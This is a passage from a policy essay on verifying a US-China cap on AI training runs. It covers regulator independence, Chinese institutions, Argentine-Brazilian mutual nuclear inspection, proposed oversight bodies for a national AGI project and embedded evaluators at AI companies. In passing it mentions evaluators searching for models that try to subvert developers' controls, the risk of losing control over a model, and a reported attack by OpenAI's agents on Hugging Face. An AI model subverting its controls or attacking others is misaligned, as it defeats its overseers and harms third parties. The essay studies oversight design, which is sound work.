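A government may be tempted to expel foreign inspectors in a crisis, but its rival will know at once. The rival may take much longer to learn that a domestic regulator has stopped asking difficult questions. Of the three claims for a domestic regulator, this one therefore holds up best against the rival's doubts, but it assumes that the treaty already admits foreign inspectors. A state that offered a regulator instead of inspections would lose this benefit.

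### An American certificate in Beijing

A Chinese official reading an American certificate would know that the president can probably dismiss the person who signed it. The official would also know a lot about how presidents have used that power, because American newspapers, court rulings and congressional reports describe the dismissals at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the privacy board in detail. If an AI regulator defied a president and kept its budget and staff, Beijing would learn about it from the same sources.

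In *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, a study of Japan and the United States, Cowhey (1993) argued that domestic politics can hold a leader to an agreement even when international circumstances don't, and that it also affects how well other countries can monitor whether a state is keeping its word. Openness helps the United States only while its regulator is working well, because it also exposes any sign that the regulator is losing its independence. That exposure may still be useful to a treaty, because China would know when to stop relying on the certificates.

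Few Chinese commentators discuss the design of American regulators, and most are more suspicious of American motives. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who think anxiety about China is distorting Washington's priorities. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026, he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. The Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In the formula's terms, these critics start with a low *p*, so even a well-protected American regulator might not convince them. They could also object that many of the regulator's experts had come from companies that wanted to hold China back.

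Some people with ties to the Chinese government are more open to cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security forum in Beijing that the two countries should strengthen their dialogue on AI because the need for it was growing. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, was less hopeful in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Before September's summit, he expected little beyond a statement of principles and thought more concrete steps "might also need some accident or crisis".

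### China's AI and nuclear regulators

China has no single AI regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China issues most of the rules for public AI services, including the security assessments and algorithm registration required since 2023. Its staff also serve as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi Jinping chairs. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology writes technical standards and promotes the industry, and the science and public security ministries have their own responsibilities. Chen Yixin, who heads the state security ministry, which runs Chinese intelligence, has also called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

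The 2023 rules would not cover most of a secret national project's work. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public. The Chinese system therefore has a gap similar to the one the US Congress left for nuclear weapons plants in 1974.

China's civil nuclear regulator looks more independent on paper. The National Nuclear Safety Administration, founded in 1984, is part of the environment ministry, and it licenses plants owned by state companies outside that ministry. IAEA teams of foreign experts reviewed the regulator in 2010 and 2016. But under a law in force since 2018, the cabinet and the Party-led military command set separate safety rules for military nuclear work.

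Another body, the China Atomic Energy Authority, handles relations with the IAEA and accounts for nuclear material. It also promotes nuclear energy and sits within the administration for defence industries. Under paragraph 81 of the model safeguards agreement, inspectors consider whether plant operators are independent of the accounting system, so this arrangement would give them a reason to look more closely.

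The Party has authority over all of these bodies. Its committees inside ministries make the important decisions, and it controls senior appointments in the regulators and the state companies they regulate. In 2017 the president of China's highest court publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. A Chinese AI regulator that could overrule the Party leadership would contradict the country's political system, so negotiators are unlikely to get one by asking for better rules on dismissal.

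Party control can still make officials afraid to break rules. The Party's discipline commission investigates and detains ministers, generals and heads of state companies, and few officials could refuse its inspectors a document. An AI inspectorate with similar backing could probably stop a laboratory or provincial government from exceeding a treaty cap against the leadership's wishes, but it could not stop a violation the leadership had ordered. If Washington thought that half of possible violations would be unauthorised, and that 30% of these and 95% of the ordered ones would pass inspection, the formula would again give 70%. Such an inspectorate would be of some value to the United States, even though it would not be independent.

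Chinese and American regulators differ less than they did before *Slaughter*, since an American regulator that gives binding orders now probably also answers to the leader whose project it checks. But an American president still faces elections, a separately elected Congress and a press that can publish leaks. The electoral leverage Dai describes has no direct equivalent in China, where a leader must worry mainly about other members of the elite.

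### A Chinese certificate in Washington

In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Leeds (1999) argued that leaders in different political systems vary in how credibly they can commit, how easily they can accept the consequences of a failed policy, and how well they can adjust when circumstances change. Her model predicts that two democracies, or two autocracies, will cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy, and historical data on relations between pairs of states fitted this prediction. This general tendency gives some reason to expect trouble between Washington and Beijing, but it doesn't rule out an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed several.

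American officials complain that they have trouble working out whom to negotiate with because several agencies oversee AI in China, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Seth Center, who led the American team in the 2024 talks, thinks China's "heavily 'scripted'" diplomacy doesn't suit a subject as new and changeable as AI. Chinese participants value informal meetings between academics and retired officials as a way to build understanding, but American officials allege that China sends spies to these meetings.

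Wang Yiwei, of Renmin University in Beijing, thinks the Party might be ready to create a "leading group" on AI. The Party has many such groups, often chaired by Xi, to make decisions that involve several agencies. A leading group would give American negotiators a counterpart with the authority to make commitments. However, it could also put the same few people in charge of promoting AI, regulating it and handling the treaty, so it would not make China's certification of its own compliance more convincing.

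Many Americans doubt that Chinese companies act separately from the state. In September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American AI systems, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry defended the practice as standard in the industry. If American officials believe the Chinese government tolerates such conduct, they will probably give little weight to its assurance that a laboratory has obeyed a treaty.

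Some analysts think the two countries can make progress without resolving these suspicions. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in cooperating on AI safety even if it doesn't trust China, share its best models or slow its own work. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement may be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. This advice is sensible for warnings and shared research, which a state can use without knowing whether its rival is honest. It helps much less with a training cap, because each side would give up something valuable on the assumption that the other had done the same.

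### ABACC and mutual inspection

Argentina and Brazil found a way for rivals to check each other without relying on either side's regulator. Since the early 1990s, experts from each country have inspected the other's nuclear plants. They work for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two countries created by treaty in July 1991 to make sure that neither diverted nuclear material to weapons. Marzo (2025), the agency's secretary, notes that both congresses approved the treaty and it took effect within five months.

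The agency divides power evenly. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), each country names two of the four members of the governing commission and provides six of the 12 officials in the secretariat. The secretary and deputy secretary, one from each country, swap jobs every year. About 100 inspectors work part-time and otherwise hold jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, so they know how nuclear plants run.

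In 2024 these inspectors carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made 61 visits to check the design of facilities. They applied 1,265 seals and used 47 of the agency's own cameras. The secretariat found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement. In 2025 the number of inspections rose to 119, with 75 facilities under safeguards, according to ABACC.

This arrangement largely removes the doubt about who controls the inspectors. An Argentine engineer inspecting a Brazilian enrichment plant has little reason to protect Brazil, a neighbour that Argentina once feared. The arrangement also made Brazil's regulator less important. For most of the agency's history, Brazil's nuclear energy commission both regulated the industry and ran research reactors and laboratories, much as the American AEC had. Brazil passed a law to separate the two jobs only in 2021, three decades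 after it began admitting Argentine inspectors.

Mutual inspection carries a different risk, that the two sides might agree to overlook each other's violations. Many of the inspectors work in the nuclear industry and so have an interest in its reputation, which makes this more likely. The IAEA therefore also applies safeguards in both countries under a further agreement in force since 1994, and the two agencies often inspect together. If the United States and China made an AI agreement, other countries would have similar reason to want a third party present.

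The two countries had also settled much of their rivalry before they inspected each other. Under military rule in the 1970s, they quarrelled over dams on the Paraná river and were suspicious of each other's nuclear programs, parts of which were outside international safeguards. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, reports that Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, wrote on a memo he received in 1974 that nuclear cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled their other disputes, including the one over the dams. In 1977 the American congressman Paul Findley proposed that they renounce nuclear explosives and monitor each other's facilities. Argentina liked the idea, but Brazil dismissed it as one citizen's initiative, and the Carter administration was sceptical.

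Argentina and Brazil settled the dam dispute in 1979, and Brazil quietly supported Argentina in the 1982 Falklands War. Argentina returned to civilian government in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* describes the decision of presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney to trust each other as "a leap of faith". They did so despite alarming discoveries, including deep shafts in the Brazilian Amazon that looked like a nuclear test site. Sarney visited Argentina's once-secret enrichment plant in 1987, and Alfonsín visited a Brazilian one the next year. Reciprocal inspections began only after a joint declaration in November 1990, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International.

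This history fits Leeds's prediction reasonably well, since the two countries settled their dispute over the dams as dictatorships and created ABACC as democracies. It also suggests that mutual inspection confirmed their trust more than it created it. They also had other reasons to agree. *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts* (2015) notes that American trade embargoes in the 1980s led Brazilian companies to support international inspections. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, found that the Brazilian officers who wanted a bomb some day were never dominant. The navy, which gained control of the program, argued against a weapon and wanted nuclear propulsion for submarines. Inspectors were therefore checking a promise that both governments largely wanted to keep.

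The United States and China are racing to build the technology that an AI treaty would limit, and each would worry about what visiting experts might learn. An inspector who sees a better training method can take the idea home without copying a file. Brazil had a milder version of this problem in 2004, when it hid parts of its uranium centrifuges from IAEA inspectors to protect the design. Brazil and the IAEA eventually agreed on a way to check the uranium without a full view of the machines. Inspectors could similarly measure an AI project's computing without reading its code, but that would do little to verify a limit on research.

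Mutual inspectors would also see only the sites their hosts opened to them. In the illustrative example, replacing a regulator of doubtful independence with the rival's own experts would raise the rival's belief from 65% to about 70%. To get closer to 83%, the rival would still need to find the hidden sites.

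## Compliance bodies proposed for a national AI project

Even if a treaty let Chinese and American experts into each other's data centres, each project would still need its own people who could spot a problem during a training run and stop it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designs a set of bodies to do this. She assumes the US government has put AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should.

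### A board with binding powers

Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, appointed much like the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The board could approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new level of computation, and the use of a finished model for particular kinds of research inside the project. Its members would have the same access to data centres, records and staff as on-site contractors have.

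The board would vote at four checkpoints: before pretraining, between pretraining and the later stages of training, before anyone in the project uses the model, and whenever the model is about to gain access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority agreed. A simple majority could approve changes that are easy to reverse, such as a new testing method.

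These rules put the burden of proof on the project. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model before training it, and concludes that pauses are likely. A president who had started the project to beat China would find a pause hard to accept.

She borrows the DNFSB's method of appointing experts but not its advisory role, which leaves the energy secretary free to reject advice. She also cites the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee of 1945, which took advice on the atomic bomb from four physicists who were not full members. She wants experts to have a vote because she expects a project's incentives to favour the less cautious side when opinions differ. Since the project would have only one leading model at a time, a single board could make the main decisions itself, whereas the NRC has to delegate much of its licensing.

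She wrote nine months before *Slaughter*, under which the president could probably dismiss the members of a board with binding powers. The supermajority rule offers some protection if a president leaves seats empty, but it wouldn't stop a president from filling them with supporters of the project. Candidates independent of the project would also be scarce once it had started recruiting.

Her emergency rules also have a gap. Keeping a run paused requires approval from increasingly senior people, while restarting it requires a board vote. If the board had no quorum, the first rule would seem to end the pause, but the second would seem to continue it. Congress would have to specify in the law that the run stays paused in that case.

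### Auditors, risk estimates and a verification laboratory

Hastings-Woodhouse would add a special inspector general, like the ones Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. Existing inspectors general and GAO could audit the project's spending and management, but she doubts they have the expertise to judge whether its safety methods work.

A separate risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each serious outcome, including loss of control over the model, at every checkpoint, but would have no part in deciding how to respond. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned that mixing risk estimates with decisions about how to respond can distort the estimates. It did not recommend separate staff, however, because the two groups might communicate badly with each other. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers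 separate staff who meet the safety teams often, because the pressure to beat a rival could affect how people see the danger. She concedes that nobody has a reliable method for forecasting AI catastrophes, so the board might have to base its votes on estimates that are little better than guesses.

For similar reasons, she would separate the analysts who track China's progress from the people building AGI, who would benefit from exaggerating that progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project less careful.

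She also proposes a research project on treaty verification at one of the Energy Department's laboratories, possibly Sandia. It would study how to detect unauthorised training from a site's electricity use and how to build chips that block forbidden work. Its staff would need less access to secrets than the AGI developers, so they could work with foreign scientists. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions while both countries kept building weapons.

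| Body | What it receives | What it decides or reports | What it would lack as a witness for foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Safety cases and technical reports | Whether training or internal use may go ahead | Members a rival has reason to trust, and any duty to judge treaty compliance |
| Special inspector general | Project records and staff complaints | Whether safety procedures are followed and work | Protection from dismissal, and a way to share secret findings abroad |
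| Risk monitoring team | Test results at each checkpoint | Probabilities of serious harm | Evidence that an outsider could check |
| Intelligence division | Information about rivals | Forecasts and crisis plans | Any independence from the state it serves |
| Verification project | Research funds and outside expertise | New ways to check an agreement | Authority to inspect the AGI project |

These bodies would mainly protect Americans from their own government's AI. Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately confines the board to technical safety and leaves strategy and diplomacy to others. A training run could therefore exceed a treaty's cap by 20% and still pass all four checkpoints, because a model over the cap can still be safe. Congress would have to have the board enforce the cap as well, and the verification project would have to produce something that the rival could check for itself.

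### Outside assessors inside AI companies

No government is known to have tried such bodies on an AI project, but two American companies began letting outside assessors work inside their offices in the second half of 2026. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company admit outside teams to verify its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that governments place in some banks, in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

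Assessors inside a company can see what happens during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier. Such tests would be just as poor at showing how much computation went into a model.

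Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

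METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than 11 weeks at the company, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

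The public cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how far they have to take METR's word.

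Anthropic can keep its methods from competitors and still give the public a useful conclusion. This is much harder under a treaty, because the government that has to be convinced is also the competitor. The evidence most likely to convince Beijing about an American project's training could also be the evidence most likely to help a Chinese project, so American officials would have the same reason as Anthropic to redact it.

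The assessment also produced a dispute much like the one over the invented training run. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

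Anthropic's public wording was defensible, and the lower count for the training run might have been too. But only someone who had seen the private report could tell readers how close the company was to the threshold. In a smaller case, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion, although METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence.

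Deeper access can also lead to more redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block publication entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the review drew only on the company's internal risk report. The evaluators who examined Anthropic's research speed had much greater access, and the company removed far more from their work.

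OpenAI's terms are tighter. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced pilots on 16 November with METR, the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls.

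Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish results about it. The same restriction would remove most of the value of assessing a national project, which might never release its models. However, Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a national project's assessors could similarly report to a closed committee of Congress.

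*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another condition, under which Apollo Research may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule prevents assessors from publishing gossip as fact, but a government could use it to hold back an engineer's account of a treaty breach.

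Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that talking to employees helps outsiders find what they have missed. She criticised OpenAI for mostly limiting those conversations to approved staff and for giving no assessor access to its internal messages. OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

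Gyges, writing before Anthropic announced its terms, objects to the whole approach, arguing that METR has too few people, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that a company can withdraw whatever authority it gives them. The last objection is the most serious for a government project, because a government could withdraw the assessors' authority if they found something it couldn't tolerate.

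In the Gujarat audit experiment, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, and a second team rechecked the readings. These remedies might help here too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies provide access and computing. But the companies still choose their assessors, and no second team routinely repeats the work. Governments could change both by law. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

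### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government already tests advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded the center as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. Hastings-Woodhouse sees it as an obvious source of experts for her board.

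The center would suit some of the technical work. A treaty needs an exact method for counting operations, including those a team repeats after a fault, and NIST has been writing measurement standards for more than a century. If the Energy Department or the Pentagon ran the AI project, the center would also be outside that department.

It would make a poor regulator in its 2025 form, because it relies on voluntary agreements and cannot demand a model or stop a training run. Its leaders answer to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president, and the administration can choose a new director without a Senate vote. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would take over as director. The Commerce Department also promotes American technology abroad, so it has an interest in American AI succeeding even if another department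 builds it.

Beijing would have further reasons for doubt. The Commerce Department enforces the export controls that keep advanced chips from China. NIST has also lost foreigners' trust before. In 2013, documents from Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) had weakened a NIST standard for generating the random numbers used in encryption. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. NIST may have acted in good faith, but foreign users had relied on its standard without knowing what the NSA had done to it.

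The center could write the counting method and run tests for a separate regulator. Congress could instead make the center the regulator, but its director would probably be as easy to dismiss as the board's members.

### A training run that exceeds the cap

Suppose all these bodies exist during the hypothetical training run. The treaty caps each run at 10²⁷ operations, and Congress has told the board to enforce the cap. Outside inspectors work at the site, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. The site's 100,000 H100 chips run at half speed, performing about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations a day.

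The table gives one possible sequence. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed the emergency stop and the one-hour report, while the other deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | Who acts | By when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the run is close to the cap | Resident inspectors with chip meters | At 90% of the cap | Inspectors tested at AI companies; treaty meters proposed but untested |
| Stop the run | Any engineer or inspector, through a duty officer | Immediately | Proposed; tested elsewhere, in factories |
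| Report the stop | Whoever asked for it | Within an hour, then to the board within several more | Proposed; tested elsewhere, for urgent intelligence |
| Decide whether the run broke the cap | The board | Within 48 hours | Binding decisions tested elsewhere, by nuclear regulators; untested for an AI treaty |
| Tell the other party | A permanent notification centre | Within 24 hours of the decision | Tested elsewhere, for missiles and disease; untested for AI |
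| Override the board | The president, in writing | Before the run restarts | Untested |

The project's own count never reaches the cap because it leaves out the repeated work and the later stage, but the meters count everything. A warning at 90% of the cap would give the inspectors about 23 days before the run reached it. The chips would need another 47 days to exceed the cap by 20%.

A reporting rule based on growth in computation could miss the breach. Hastings-Woodhouse cites OpenAI's rule of testing models each time computation doubles, after adjusting for better training methods. If the methods stayed the same and the team reported at 0.6 × 10²⁷ operations, its next report would be due at 1.2 × 10²⁷, when the run was already 20% over the limit of 10²⁷. The treaty would therefore need its own reporting trigger. If the project did the work at a hidden site, none of the later steps would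 happen.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, an engineer would ask the duty officer to halt the run and then justify the request to the audit and risk teams within an hour. Toyota gives its production workers similar authority to stop the line when they suspect a fault. Someone could abuse this power to sabotage the AI project, so a longer pause would need approval from senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling the internal report on a government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, that system cut the average time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

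An hour's delay would add only about 0.02% of the cap to the total. A regulator whose questions go unanswered is a far greater problem. The DNFSB's staff spent five months trying to discuss fire safety at the Nevada laboratory. In that time, these chips could have performed about 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 64% of the cap.

The board would have to decide whether repeated work counts. Its decision would be much more credible if the two governments had settled the question before the run. An AI treaty could create a joint commission to discuss such questions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for the ABM Treaty. Without an agreed answer, the board's members would have to choose an interpretation knowing which one the president preferred.

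Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that if the United States paused its project because of a serious danger, it should tell China and ideally provide evidence that China could verify. But she does not say which office should tell China or set a deadline for doing so. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also relies on the state to report its own breach.

Other agreements offer models. The International Health Regulations, which nearly every country has joined, give a government 48 hours to assess an urgent outbreak, then 24 hours to report it if it could become an international emergency. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open permanent centres for exchanging messages about missile tests and other military matters. A similar centre for AI could send the board's decision without waiting for a summit or a new negotiation. But governments have reported outbreaks late despite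 the regulations, and a message centre can send only what its government gives it.

The treaty could also penalise states less for violations they report themselves. The American EPA waives or reduces some penalties for companies that find their own violations, disclose them within 21 days and correct them. An AI treaty might let a state keep its other rights if it promptly reported an accidental overrun and deleted the model. This approach is untested between rival states, and it could encourage a state to exceed the cap on purpose, learn what it could and then report the overrun as an accident.

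Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president halt a run immediately but give the board the final decision on restarting it. A president who objected could still replace the board's members or rely on an attorney general's opinion that repeated work does not count. If the law kept the run stopped until a supermajority voted to resume it, the president could not restart the chips just by dismissing members, but might do so by appointing new ones or through a compliant project director.

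The president could more easily block the message to Beijing. American law gives the president control over diplomacy, and an official who sent secret information to China without permission could go to prison. The special inspector general might inform a congressional committee, which could threaten the project's budget, as senators did over the space-based missile shield. But the committee might also want to keep the breach secret, especially if its members feared that China was about to overtake the United States.

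The notice would therefore be most reliable if no US official had to send it. Meters could send the running total directly to both governments, much as some IAEA equipment at nuclear plants sends data to the agency. A president could order the project to disconnect the meters, but China would see the signal stop. China would then have to decide whether the US had breached the treaty or the equipment had failed. No one has tested such a system on a frontier training run.

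A president could also leave the treaty openly. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, and New START required three months. If an AI treaty had a similar clause and the president kept the run paused during the notice period, China would have three to six months to prepare for the end of the cap. If the president instead secretly restarted the run and suppressed the board's decision, China might learn of the breach only after the model was finished.
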